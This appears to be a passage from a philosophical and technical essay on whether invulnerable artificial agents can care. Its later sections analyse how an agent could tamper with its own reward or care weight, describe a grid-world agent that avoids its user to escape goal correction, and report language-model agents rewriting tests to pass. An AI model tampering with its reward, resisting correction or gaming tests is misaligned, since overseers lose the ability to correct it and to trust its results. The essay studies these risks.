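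Erosion can also be hard to see. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Harmful advice increased the models' inclination to seek resources for themselves and comply with dangerous requests far more than correct advice did. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it answers. Until three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, even though measurements of its internal state had been shifting steadily. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the answers shifted steadily too.

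The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it wasn't hiding bad intentions. Thinking before it answered seems to have overridden inclinations that had already changed. A robot whose concern for people had faded might likewise keep treating them well whenever it had time to think, and stop when its operator shortened its reasoning to save money.

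## Whether anything can matter to a being with nothing at stake

Some philosophers have thought that an agent without needs couldn't want anything, including to help people. Epicurus taught that a blessed and immortal being has no troubles and makes none for others, so it feels neither anger nor favour, since both are signs of weakness. The self-sufficient creature that Hume imagined still loved itself, but on this stricter view, a being that nothing could harm would have no reason to prefer any outcome to any other.

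If that is right, an agent that made itself perfectly safe would stop caring about people, whatever its designers had put in its reward function. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the most developed argument for this view. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, quotes his later remark that physical danger during the Second World War may have helped lead him to think about the body.

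### Living as a task

Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, an animal lasts only by continually replacing its matter through metabolism. Jonas explained this difference in a 1991 lecture, "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality", published in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (2009). If a biologist examined an animal again after a long interval and found exactly the same matter in it, she would conclude that it had died soon after her first visit.

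Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism doesn't depend on any particular piece of matter, but it must keep taking in new matter. Need exists only where "existence is unassured and identity a continual task", according to a passage quoted in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020).

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas used this idea to criticize cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A homing torpedo senses its target and corrects its course, so cyberneticists described it as having a purpose. Jonas replied that sensing and steering don't amount to purpose without some concern to connect them. An organism has something to be concerned about because it must keep functioning to exist, whereas the torpedo exists whether or not it is running.

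The lecture goes further. Jonas says that we cling only to what someone or something could take from us, and suggests that mortality may be the narrow gate through which value entered an indifferent universe. He admits that this is speculation. Put together, these ideas give an argument with five premises:

1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps acting to maintain itself.
2. It can therefore cease to exist at any time, and needs things from the world to prevent this.
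3. Because of this need, its own existence matters to it.
4. Nothing else can matter to a being unless its own existence does.
5. A being's existence can matter to it only if it could lose it.

It follows that nothing matters to a being that can't cease to exist, so such a being can't care about anyone. This conclusion depends only on premises 4 and 5. The other premises explain how things could come to matter to mortal organisms, but they leave open whether things could matter to other beings in some other way.

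The argument also does little to explain concern for others. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux report that the philosopher Paul Ricœur doubted biology could support an ethics, because it shows only that life has an interest in continuing to live. They answer that Jonas saw more than this in organisms, which have to open themselves to the world to survive. But a wolf is open to the world in this sense when it hunts. At most, then, Jonas identified a condition for caring about anything, and kindness would need a further explanation.

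### Robots that exist when they are switched off

Some roboticists used the argument to work out what their machines lacked. They belonged to the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that minds grow out of what living things do to maintain themselves. Ezequiel Di Paolo wrote that we can say a robot cares about what it is doing only as a figure of speech. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss a robot with two inputs that its designer had labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affected what the robot did, but Froese and Ziemke argue that only an observer would take them for a desire to eat or drink.

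Froese and Ziemke concluded that a machine with purposes of its own would have to generate its own identity, as a cell does when it builds the membrane that holds it together. Ordinary robots don't meet this standard. A robot that runs out of power is still the same robot and works again when somebody charges it, so its existence doesn't depend on anything it does. They thought that building a machine with a full metabolism was impractical, if not impossible.

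By this standard, Yoshida and Man's agents never had anything at stake. Their hunger is a number in a program, much like the robot's labelled inputs, and when it gets too large, the program starts another episode. Man and Damasio wanted machines with more to lose, but a soft robot that someone can patch and restart is much closer to the torpedo than to a cell. So if Jonas is right, the vulnerability proposal has a problem even before its agents secure their needs.

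An agent with a real metabolism would raise a different question, because one of the two conditions in Jonas's definition of need can hold without the other. A king with full granaries still has to eat. If his supply were guaranteed forever, his existence would be assured, but maintaining it would still be a continual task. If the task is what makes things matter, securing a need would leave care intact, and only eliminating the need would threaten it. If the danger is what makes things matter, care should weaken as the danger shrinks, but people don't generally care less about their children when a doctor halves their risk of dying that year.

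### From staying alive to valuing life

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it will burn in oxygen but not in argon. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, point out that nobody concludes that the flame values oxygen. They use the example against the enactive claim that a bacterium swimming towards sugar finds the sugar valuable because of how its body and surroundings interact. They reject only that inference, and leave open whether another argument could show that organisms have purposes. But if self-maintenance were enough to make existence matter to a being, as premise 3 seems to require, the flame's existence would matter to the flame too.

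Di Paolo's answer, which Froese and Ziemke adopt, is that organisms also have "adaptivity", meaning that they register whether they are approaching the limits of what they can survive and change course before they reach them. A flame, by contrast, doesn't move away from a draught. This is a real difference, but it is a difference in control, and a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock at 10% charge has a simple version of the same control. Froese and Ziemke would say that the vacuum cleaner doesn't produce itself, and that self-production and adaptivity are both necessary. But they concede in a footnote that their view of how meaning arises doesn't follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the whole theory is.

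Being fragile isn't enough either. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three kinds of fragility (systemic, processual and thermodynamic) and illustrate them with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of a computer simulation called the Game of Life. A glider can vanish when it runs into another pattern, but it would be strange to infer that this matters to the glider.

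Parental care is a problem for premise 4, that nothing else can matter unless one's own existence does. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. Marcos criticises Jonas for leaving reproduction out of his account of organisms. This omission matters here because natural selection favours animals that leave descendants even when this shortens their own lives. Di Paolo, in a review of *The Phenomenon of Life*, asks whether values such as care of offspring could outgrow the value of staying alive from which they supposedly derive. He says that Jonas doesn't answer this, and that the answer would also bear on whether a machine without a metabolism could have purposes of its own.

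The octopus makes it hard to believe that animals pursue everything for their own survival, though she doesn't refute Jonas, since she is mortal and had to stay alive long enough to lay eggs. Jonas came close to the same view in the lecture, where he argues that abilities that evolved as means to survival become part of what an animal wants to preserve. A very sick person who wants to live wants to keep thinking and feeling, not just digesting. Jonas calls the capacity to feel the mother of all values. If so, survival may matter because it allows feeling to continue, which would reverse the order in premise 4.

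Di Paolo's own robots suggest that an agent could also lose a habit. In a simulation published in 2000, he used artificial evolution to produce robots that approached lights. Their simulated neurons changed their connections only when their activity left a certain range. When he swapped a robot's left and right light sensors, it at first steered away from lights. This pushed its neurons' activity out of range, their connections changed, and in some cases the robot eventually learned to approach lights again. The robot didn't need light to continue existing, but the swap disrupted a way of behaving that had become tied to its internal stability. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) considers whether habits might count as self-sustaining identities beyond that of the organism. If they do, an agent with a guaranteed energy supply could still have something at stake in its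 habits, perhaps including a habit of looking after someone.

The claim that we cling only to what we could lose, which supports premise 5, is also doubtful. A woman who once pulled a child out of a river may treasure having done so for the rest of her life, even though nothing can now undo it. She could forget the rescue, but she values the fact that the child lived, not her memory of it. A being that can't die can also still be harmed. In the *Iliad*, a spear wounds the god Ares in the belly and he bellows with pain, though he is immortal. Similarly, an AI with perfect backups might be impossible to destroy but still be open to damage. Even if its existence couldn't matter to it, as premise 5 implies, its injuries still might.

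### What immortals would lack

Martha Nussbaum's essay *Transcending Humanity* (1990) starts with Odysseus, who is offered immortality if he stays with the goddess Calypso but chooses to go home to Penelope, who will grow old. Nussbaum argues that by accepting, he would have given up more than his wife, because much of what we admire in people depends on human limits. Nobody can be brave without risking something, and winning a race is no achievement for a runner whose body never tires. Generosity and justice also matter because people can go hungry.

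This claim is about which virtues a god could have, and Nussbaum uses it mainly to question whether people should want to become gods. It doesn't show that nothing would matter to a god. A nurse who is immune to a disease needs no courage to treat patients who have it, but she may care about them as much as a nurse who could catch it.

Nussbaum's point creates a difficulty for the idea that care shows itself in sacrifice. An omnipotent being gives up nothing when it helps, so its help can't reveal how much it cares. No artificial agent will be in that position. An agent whose needs are secure gives up less by helping, but it still gives up something. A robot with unlimited energy can't be in two places at once, so if it spends the afternoon with a lonely patient, it gives up whatever else it wanted to do.

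Samuel Scheffler gives a different argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He thinks valuing something involves giving it priority over other things, and that we have to set priorities because our time is limited. Someone who would live forever could always postpone a friendship or a piece of work. Scheffler adds that ideas such as danger, illness and loss get much of their meaning from the possibility of death, so an immortal might do little that we would recognise as valuing.

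This would be a serious problem for an immortal living among other immortals. But an immortal who lives among people can't postpone everything, because the people will die. If two friends are dying in different cities, it has to choose which one to sit with. An artificial agent could avoid that choice by sending a copy of itself to each friend, but its time with each would still be limited.

Scheffler's book also contains some of the best evidence that people's values don't rest on their own survival. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Scheffler expects that many of them would lose interest in projects such as cancer research and would feel grief or despair. If he is right, a good deal of what matters to us depends on what happens to other people after we die, when it can no longer affect us.

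### A god who needs nothing

Many religious believers have thought that an invulnerable being can care, and that God does. Thomas Aquinas held that God has no needs and can't suffer, but loves creatures by willing good things for them. In his view, God is merciful because he relieves misery, without being saddened by it. People have worshipped such a God for centuries without finding the idea obviously contradictory, which counts against the claim that a being that can't be harmed can't care. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people can miss a contradiction, and some believers have wondered whether a God who is never saddened by our suffering really loves us.

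Jonas preferred a God who had something to lose. Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo describe a myth he wrote, in which God gave up his own being so that the world could exist. Manchester Jewish Studies' *Darwin's Jews* reproduces part of it, including Jonas's reference to the deity's "prodigal stake" in the world. This God doesn't need food to survive, but he has a stake in how the world turns out, and he put himself at risk by letting it go its own way.

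In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Harry Frankfurt says that a person who cares about something "makes himself vulnerable to losses and susceptible to benefits", depending on how that thing fares. For example, a man who has never been ill becomes vulnerable to illness in a new way when his daughter is born, because she can fall ill. Jonas argues that vulnerability comes first and makes care possible, but in Frankfurt's description care can come first and create a new vulnerability.

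Someone could accept this and still hold that only beings who were already vulnerable can start to care, but Frankfurt disagreed. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he writes that an omnipotent agent has nothing to fear from loving, because nothing can happen to it, whereas people have to be careful about whom they love. So care makes us vulnerable only because we can't guarantee that what we love will be safe. An agent that grew more powerful might be able to protect people better and so have less to fear on their behalf, but this wouldn't mean it cared about them less.

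### Three agents that can't be hurt

Suppose a coupled agent has always been guaranteed everything it needs, and learned to recognise people's needs from recordings. By the earlier derivation, it would still have a reason to help people. If such a lasting motive is enough for care, the claim that only vulnerable beings can care is false.

A follower of Jonas would answer that the agent's behaviour resembles care but nothing matters to it. This answer shifts the argument from need to feeling. It is plausible that nothing matters to a being that can't feel, so at least that part of Jonas's view may survive. It is not known whether something that has never needed anything can feel, and no experiment described so far bears on this question.

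An agent that has never been vulnerable might also find people hard to understand. In Di Paolo's summary, Jonas holds that only life can know life, so a disembodied god might doubt whether living things have any inner life at all. Such a difficulty would be a serious handicap in a carer because it would make the agent's help less reliable, but it wouldn't show that the agent had no wish to help.

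The case of an agent that used to be vulnerable is easier to judge. If a mother takes a treatment that makes her body indestructible and ends her need for food and air, premises 4 and 5 imply that her child stops mattering to her at that moment. This is very hard to believe, because the treatment hasn't changed her memories or attachments. Jonas's image of a narrow gate allows a more modest claim, compatible with the mother's case, that care has to begin in a being with something to lose but can then outlast the danger. The case doesn't show that her care would last for a thousand years, and Scheffler's argument may have more force over that period, as she outlives everyone who gave her a reason to hurry.

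An agent that is safe itself may love someone who isn't. In the *Iliad*, Zeus sees that his mortal son Sarpedon is about to die in battle. He considers saving him, but Hera warns that other gods will then want to rescue their own sons, so Zeus lets him die and sends a rain of blood in his honour. Zeus grieves even though nothing threatens his own existence. If his grief counts as a harm to him, then it is true that a being nothing can harm doesn't care about anyone who might come to harm. But that version of the thesis no longer gives designers a reason to make an agent mortal, since caring about someone else already gives the agent something to lose.

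Jonas's ethics fits this case better than his biology does. His model of responsibility is a parent with a newborn, as the Center for Humans and Nature explains in *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*. The duty to care comes from the child's vulnerability and the parent's power to help. Jonas thinks we recognise the value of a life like the child's because we are living beings too, so the parent's own mortality helps her recognise that value. But the child has a claim on her even if she is in no danger herself, and her responsibility grows with her power to help.

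## Altering one's own internal states

An artificial agent might be able to stop caring about another's need just by deciding to, which a mother can't do when her baby is hungry. Whatever makes the agent care is somewhere in its program, and a capable agent may find out where. It could then tamper, which means lowering its drive without meeting the need, by changing the reading, set point or weight that registers it. An agent that tampers could lose its care at any time, even if that care had never depended on needs of its own.

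### What there is to change

An agent with homeostatic coupling could alter the reading of its own energy, the reading of its partner's energy, the set point for either, or the coupling weight w. Yoshida and Man's agents can only move, eat and handle food, so they can't make any of these changes, but their food-sharing game shows what an agent would gain by making them.

With w at 0.5 and the same formula for both drives, a Possessor with High energy lowers its total drive from 1.55 to 0.08 by feeding a Low Partner, the fall of 1.47 calculated earlier. If it tampers with w instead, setting it to 0, the Partner drops out of the sum and the total falls by 1.50, to 0.05. Tampering lowers the drive slightly more because even a well-fed Partner adds 0.03. Its effect also lasts, because a Possessor whose w is 0 will never again have a reason to feed its Partner, even though a Partner with High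 energy has a 10% chance of becoming hungry again at every step.

| What the Possessor does | Fall in its drive | What it then wants for a hungry Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Passes food | 1.47 | To feed it |
| Fixes its reading of the Partner at High | 1.47 | Nothing |
| Makes Low the Partner's preferred level | 1.47 | To keep it hungry |
| Sets w to 0 | 1.50 | Nothing |
| Sets w to −0.5 | 3.00 | To keep it hungry |

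Two of these changes could make the Possessor hostile to the Partner, unless the program refuses negative weights. If the Possessor makes Low the preferred level for the Partner, feeding the Partner raises the Possessor's drive by 1.47. If it makes w negative, the Partner's hunger lowers the Possessor's drive, and a more negative weight lowers it further. Losing a need could make an agent indifferent but gave it no reason to become hostile.

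Tampering is better than feeding by only 0.03 here, but the gap grows if helping takes the agent away from something else. Suppose the Possessor has secure energy, passes food at every step, and misses 0.01 of reward from another activity each time. With the discount of 0.99 per step that Yoshida and Man use, the missed reward adds up to 1. Feeding the Partner is then worth 0.47, so an agent that couldn't edit itself would still do it. An agent that could edit itself would get 1.50 by tampering instead.

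An agent has less to gain by falsifying its own energy reading. In Yoshida and Man's open-field world, each step uses 0.001 of energy, and an agent below −0.7 can't move. If an agent at the set point fixed its reading there and stopped eating, it would be unable to move after about 700 steps, and the simulation would end after about 1,000. The Partner's hunger doesn't harm an agent in this way if the agent no longer needs the Partner. Self-preservation therefore gives such an agent a reason to keep its own energy reading accurate, but not to keep w.

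### Which drive the agent counts

Reward is the drive now minus the drive at the next step. Tampering, which changes w from 0.5 to 0, earns 1.50 only if the later drive is computed with the new weight. With the old weight, the drive stays at 1.55 because the Partner is still hungry, so tampering earns nothing. An agent therefore has a reason to tamper if it judges plans by the drive signal it will later receive. If it judges them by what it values now, it feeds the Partner, because feeding earns 1.47 and tampering earns 0.

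*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves general results of this kind for agents that can rewrite their own goals at any moment. An agent they call hedonistic scores each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. For such an agent, no plan is better than adopting a goal that gives everything the top score.

A realistic agent, in their terms, scores the future by its present goals and foresees that it will act on whatever goals it gives itself. If it starts with the best plan, every later version of itself that it chooses will also act optimally by the original goals. An ignorant agent also scores the future by its present goals, but it assumes it will keep acting on them however it changes itself. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and might damage itself by accident. An ignorant Possessor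 could delete w to free memory and expect to keep feeding the Partner.

These results assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. They also don't rule out tampering with observations, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent replace its goal with one that is always satisfied. A realistic agent leaves the bug alone, because it would play worse chess afterwards. But the proof does not rule out that it would alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. In the case of care, the proof covers changes to w and the set points, but not changes to the reading of the Partner's energy.

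*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also deals with false readings. One of its examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. The car has changed the information it uses to check whether it has reached its goal, but not the goal itself.

One remedy, from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, is to calculate reward from what the agent believes about the world. A car that had exploited the bug would know it was still in the garage, so it would earn no reward. Similarly, a Possessor that had fixed its gauge at High would know it had, and its drive would reflect its best estimate of how hungry the Partner really was. Hibbard admits in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the agent needs an accurate model of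 the world, but he adds that an agent without one has more basic problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The part of the program that calculates reward must also be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, and how the agent represents them can change as it learns. The 2019 paper does not cover rewards that come from inside the agent, such as those from a homeostatic drive. Its results therefore apply to coupling only by analogy, although the arithmetic of the food-sharing game suggests a similar conclusion.

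### What a tamperer still wants

An agent that had tampered might seem harmless, since it would already have everything it wanted. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), argue that it could still want to survive. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward. If r is the average reward the agent expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box no later than when the probability that it has one exceeds

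1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 has to be about 67% sure before it gambles on the box, and one that expects 0.9 has to be about 91% sure. An agent that does well in the real world therefore has to be surer before it gambles, but it may still do so.

Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal by letting the world change its code. The agent can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stays the same, so all it has left to do is protect the code. Under some simplifying conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. Unlike a person on drugs, it can still reason and receive information about its surroundings. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, removing threats and negotiating as ways a deluded agent might make itself safe. Other people would matter to it only as dangers or as protection.

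This is a problem for the vulnerability proposal. Being mortal does not stop an agent from tampering with its concern for others, and it gives the agent its own survival to pursue once that concern is gone. A Possessor that had set w to 0 would still eat, avoid accidents and guard its food supply.

Only one of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider avoids constant use of the box. It wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, and observations it had written itself would teach it nothing about the world outside the box. An agent that wanted its partner to be well, rather than only wanting its own drive to be low, would have a similar reason to leave the box alone. Most of these claims rest on informal arguments about idealised agents that no computer could run, so they show what an incentive favours, not what a real machine would do.

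### Why people refuse the pill

Byrnes doubts that agents that learn the way brains do would usually be hedonistic in this sense. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes such an agent as a planner, which acts on its current desires, and a learning process, which keeps editing those desires to match the reward. When an unexpected reward arrives, the learning process makes whatever the agent is thinking about more desirable. That could be the reward signal itself, but more often it is food or a friend.

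Once a desire predicts a reward well, there is no error left to correct, so later discoveries about the same reward change little. A child learns that candy is good, and years later she learns that eating it goes with certain signals in her brain, but this doesn't make her long for the signals. Byrnes therefore expects an agent to have at most a weak desire for reward itself, and that desire competes with everything else the agent wants.

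Byrnes applies this to a mathematician who longs to solve a great problem. She would refuse a pill that gave her a false memory of having solved it, or one that only produced the same good feeling, since that would be much like cocaine. But she might well accept a pill that led her to a different important discovery and won her the admiration of people she respects. Byrnes suggests that her desire for the solution grew out of built-in rewards for resolving confusion and for being admired. She wants to understand something and to be admired, and she still has those desires when she decides about the pill.

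An agent that wants its partner to be fed might know that it would feel no distress after setting w to 0, and still find the plan repellent because the partner would starve. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

This protection is strongest before the agent has tried the edit. When someone takes an addictive drug, the learning process registers the reward, and the person then wants the drug. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to start wanting cigarettes. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An agent that cared about its partner could likewise refuse to set w to 0 even for a minute to see what it was like. But it would have to know in advance what the edit did. An agent that made the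 edit by accident while tidying its own code might get the reward before it could object.

An agent can also use this foresight to protect bad desires. If it cared nothing for people and understood that certain experiences would lead it to care, it could avoid them.

A critic of Byrnes's account thought it relied on a delicate balance. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed. The critic replied that a slightly cleverer agent would notice the wire behind the button, and then the circuit at the end of the wire. Byrnes answered that the agent could understand the wiring completely without wanting to cut into it, just as a person can understand how cocaine works without wanting any. That seems right, but it means the agent's care depends on learning to want the right thing before discovering how to trigger the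 reward directly.

### When an agent might still give up caring

People who try to change the world usually don't want to lose the wish to change it. Byrnes imagines someone leading a long disarmament project who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He would refuse, because taking it would make the project fail. An agent that wants particular things to happen in the distant future has the same reason to protect its desires. Byrnes thinks we should expect this by default but not treat it as inevitable, because an agent can have other desires too. Young radicals may tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many older people are glad their desires have changed and think they are wiser for it. An agent that wanted to become wiser might likewise accept a change in what it cared about.

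An agent that judges by its present values could also lose them gradually. Suppose that the Possessor often has a chance to lower the Partner's drive by 1, and that helping raises its own drive by anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. With w at 0.5, it helps whenever its own drive would rise by less than 0.5. Judged by that weight, going straight to 0 would mean an average loss of 0.125 per chance. Going to 0.49 would mean a loss of only 0.00005, because the agent would give up only help that was barely worth giving. Fifty such steps bring w to 0. If the agent judges each step by the weight it has at the time, the losses add up to 0.0025, so a slightly faster program at each step might be enough to persuade it. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent avoids this because it foresees the later choices that the first step would lead it to make.

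Security makes the early steps easier. If a secured agent's own drive never rises by more than 0.1 when it helps, it can cut w from 0.5 to 0.1 without changing its behavior. It would have no reason to resist the cut unless it expected its needs to return. But if a shortage came, it would care a fifth as much as before.

The 2019 paper's argument that an agent will preserve its goals assumes that those goals affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can inspect the goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might then change its goals to convince others that it will cooperate, which could be a reason to raise w. But a thief who could see that w was high might threaten to starve the Partner unless the Possessor handed over its food. If w were 0, the threat would be pointless and the thief might not bother to make it, so concern for the Partner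 could be a reason to lower w to 0.

These arguments also apply to built-in social drives, because none of them depends on where the care came from. In an agent with Sympathy Reward, some part of the program has to register whom the agent likes, estimate how that person feels and set how much the feeling counts. The agent could alter any of these just as it could alter w. Human experience is weak evidence of whether it would, because, as Byrnes notes, brain surgery is a lot harder than modifying code.

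Byrnes's default argument is that an agent that really cared about people would judge such changes by that care and reject them, so a design that worked at all should also tend to survive self-modification. He doesn't treat this as settled. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he debates himself about one of his designs, which would make an AI take pride in being honest. His pessimistic side asks whether anything so convoluted could be stable in an agent with an "unprecedented capacity for self-modification". His optimistic side replies that the idea is encouraging and that a simpler principle may lie behind it. That reply gives a reason to keep working on the design, but it doesn't answer whether the design would be stable.

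### Addiction and altered test scores

Drug use is the closest thing in animals to tampering with their own internal states. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017), Keramati, Gutkin and colleagues extended their model of drive to cocaine. In this model, cocaine is rewarding because it quickly corrects a deviation from a set point, but long use slowly moves the set point itself. For example, a dose that raises an internal condition from 0 to 10 is enough when the set point is 10, but not once it has moved to 20. Their simulations reproduced how animals take more and more of the drug and how a small dose can set off a relapse. Experiments with rats confirmed some of the model's new predictions.

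Electrodes can have an even stronger effect. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre, and pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep. Real animals may therefore neglect food and sleep for an internal signal, even though they need both to survive.

But the rats learned from the reward after it came, and the shift in the set point was a side effect of the drug, so these animals did not deliberately change their motives. Addiction also does not show that care has gone. A father who spends the rent on cocaine may love his children as much as ever, in which case the drug has outweighed his care without lowering w. If anything, addiction supports Byrnes's advice to avoid some rewards altogether.

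In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers repeatedly caught language-model agents interfering with the scoring of their own work, for example by rewriting the tests that their code had to pass. This shows that capable agents can find such shortcuts and sometimes take them. But these agents altered an external test, not their own motives, and they had no drive or coupling weight to edit. It is also hard to tell whether such an agent wants the score for its own sake or has learned in training that passing the tests counts as finishing the job. Whether an agent cheats on a programming test also doesn't establish whether it cares about others.

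### Protecting the variables

The obvious remedy is to put w, the set points and the readings where the agent can't change them, perhaps on a separate chip or behind encryption. This would be well worth doing for an ignorant agent, which might otherwise delete its care by accident. It is less reliable for a hedonistic agent, which would still have a reason to tamper. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable, since a capable enough agent may get around most defences.

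An agent could also lower its drive without helping its Partner or changing its own program. If a Possessor that infers hunger from expressions could give a starving Partner the expression of a well-fed one, the Possessor's drive would fall even though w and the decoder were unchanged. Looking away might also lower the drive.

Designers can make false readings less attractive to an agent. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less reason to falsify information it also needs in order to act. Yoshida and Man tested two designs that differ in this respect. In the first, the decoder's output supplies the Possessor's drive, but the Possessor plans from the Partner's raw expression, so a false output would lower its drive without affecting the information it plans from. In the second, the Possessor uses the decoded reading for both. Pairs survived for about 2,625 steps with the first design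 and 2,812 with the second. The difference is not significant, so using one reading for both purposes seems to do no harm. But it would discourage tampering only in an agent that had some use for knowing how the Partner was.

Byrnes suggests finding the idea of "the reward signal itself" in an agent's model of the world and fixing its appeal at neutral. The agent could then know about the signal without wanting it. Unlike a lock on w, this would weaken the motive to tamper, but it requires tools that can find the right idea in a very complicated network.

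An agent that protects its values also protects any mistakes in them. Suppose designers set w to 0.5 and later decide it should be 2, so that a hungry Possessor would feed a hungry Partner before itself. Feeding itself first is still better when judged by the present weight. The reasoning that keeps a realistic agent from cutting w to 0 would therefore also lead it to resist the increase.

Everitt and colleagues show the same conflict in a small grid world, where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent visits its user, the user corrects the mistake. An agent that takes future changes to its goals into account avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its goals will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds, but it also has no reason to guard its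 goals against accidents. Designers have to decide whether accepting correction or guarding against accidents matters more, and the answer may change once they have good evidence that the agent cares in the right way.

Byrnes is torn on this question and has no solution to the similar problem of when desires should stop updating. Locking in an agent's present values would rule out moral growth, but without a lock nobody can predict what the agent will want later.

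A lock also covers only the agent that has it. A capable agent might build a successor and leave w out, or let other machines take over looking after people. What the agent gives its successor will depend on how it makes decisions. An agent that wants its partner to be fed has a reason to build a successor that will also feed the partner.

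## Built-in sympathy as the agent grows more capable

Protecting an agent's care from change is worthwhile only if that care leads it to treat people well. Byrnes starts from human sympathy, but sympathetic people walk past beggars, and some fuss over relatives who want to be left alone. An agent much more powerful than any person could make the same mistakes on a much larger scale, and how likely that is depends on how sympathy works.

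### From a face to a feeling

Building sympathy into a brain is harder than building in hunger. A person learns everything she knows about her friends during her own life, so no gene can contain an instruction to feel bad when Zoe is sad. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a circuit that would solve this problem in four steps.

Built-in sympathy begins with crude detectors in the brainstem that react to faces, voices, touch and the way people move. Each one switches on a signal that means roughly "this thought is about a person". A predictor then learns which thoughts usually come with that signal. After enough practice, it can switch the signal on without the detectors, so remembering a friend has some of the same effect as seeing her.

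In the third step, the brain infers how the other person feels, using a second predictor that learns from one's own feelings. It learns, for example, that when the idea of distress is active in the mind, the body usually shows real distress. When the person signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that comes to mind then probably belongs to the other person, and the second predictor passes it on in a form that the hardwired circuits can use. This predictor doesn't learn during this time, so the calm state of one's own body never counts as a prediction error.

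Finally, the circuit turns the other person's apparent feeling into reward. Byrnes draws diagrams and gives no formula, but the calculation is roughly

sympathy reward = f × a × p

Here p is how happy or unhappy the other person seems, from −1 to 1. The sign f is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, so an enemy's misery is pleasant. The last factor, a, is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person, from 0 to 1, which the body registers as a brief jolt of alertness. Byrnes compares a boss and a neighbour when you like both. If a is 0.8 for the boss and 0.2 for the neighbour, the boss's misery gives a reward of −0.8 and the neighbour's only −0.2.

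The product f × a plays the same role as the weight w in homeostatic coupling, but it varies from person to person and from moment to moment. Sympathy Reward also has no set point, so it keeps rising as the other person gets happier. A coupled agent, by contrast, has no reason to do anything for a partner who lacks nothing.

The agent's own energy and safety don't appear in the formula, so securing them doesn't change it directly, though they can still affect it indirectly. The second predictor learns from the agent's own feelings, much as Yoshida and Man's decoder did, so an agent without feelings would need other training data. Byrnes also suggests that we come to see people as friends partly because they help us, for instance by feeding us when we are hungry.

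The factor a is a bigger problem, because it depends partly on whether someone can strongly affect the agent's life. As an agent becomes secure, fewer people can strongly affect it, and a might fall towards zero for everyone. An exact copy of the human circuit could therefore lose much of its sympathy along with its needs, even if nobody tampered with it. Designers don't have to copy the circuit exactly, though. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers fixing f so that everyone counts as a friend, and designers could fix a in the same way.

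### Why sympathy does not fade

*Social drives 1* explains why the thought of a large spider has to be unpleasant, as well as the sight of it. If the brain punished only the sight, someone who saw a spider could close her eyes, feel better at once, and soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. Similarly, it is unpleasant to believe that a distant friend is suffering. The robot's desire to help the nurse faded because nothing rewarded it any longer, but a desire to help a friend is still rewarded for as long as the agent thinks about her and cares how she feels.

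The predictor that recognises people in thought could still fade, just as the robot's desire did. When a friend is far away, no detector confirms that the thought of her is about a person. If the predictor treated the missing confirmation as an error each time, it would gradually stop responding. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the brain avoids this by letting the predictor learn only when the detectors fire, so the predictor keeps working unchanged when nobody is there.

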